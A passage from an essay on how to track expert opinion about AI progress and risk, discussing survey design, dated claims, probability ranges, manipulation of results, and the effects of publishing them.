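AI progress can make a claim obsolete within months. In the survey that began on April 20, 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people up to 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model that could already manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Claims without a date can change meaning less noticeably. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better than the best scientists is "too far away to be worth worrying about". A person who changes from agreeing to disagreeing by 2027 may think such AI will arrive sooner but still hold the same view of its danger.

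Surveys should retire a claim once events have decided it, and should ask its replacement alongside it for at least a year beforehand. Agreement that something has already happened shouldn't count as convergence about the future. Retired claims are still useful for checking who was right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a yearly survey that does this. For 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, notes that people often call AI progress fast without saying how fast or whether anyone expected it.

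### Is tracking worth doing?

The best argument for tracking expert opinion is that people already make claims about it, often based on signatures or a few famous names. Grace argues that the AI Impacts surveys disproved the common assumption that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. A tracker could also show which forecasts people disagree on, so governments could fund the tests most likely to inform both sides.

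A single probability can hide what people do and don't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die on which you know that one side has a star and that up to four sides could have one. You might reasonably say 1/6 if asked how confident you are of rolling a star, and 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up. Two people who agree completely about the die could give these different answers, and a tracker would record a large disagreement. Asking for a lowest and a highest reasonable probability would reduce the problem but make the survey longer.

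People could also try to manipulate the results. A campaign can easily produce 200 posts or signatures, and a company can publish reassuring documents before a vote on regulation. Choosing a group of authors in advance and counting each author once makes this much harder. It doesn't stop those authors from exaggerating in public, which is another reason to keep their survey answers confidential.

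Publishing the results might change the opinions they describe. In the institute's exchange, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their peers would change their minds. If authors moved towards a published average for that reason, the tracker would cause some of the convergence it reported. The tracker's organizers could reduce this effect by collecting each year's answers before releasing the previous year's results, and could measure it by showing the results to only a random half of the authors.
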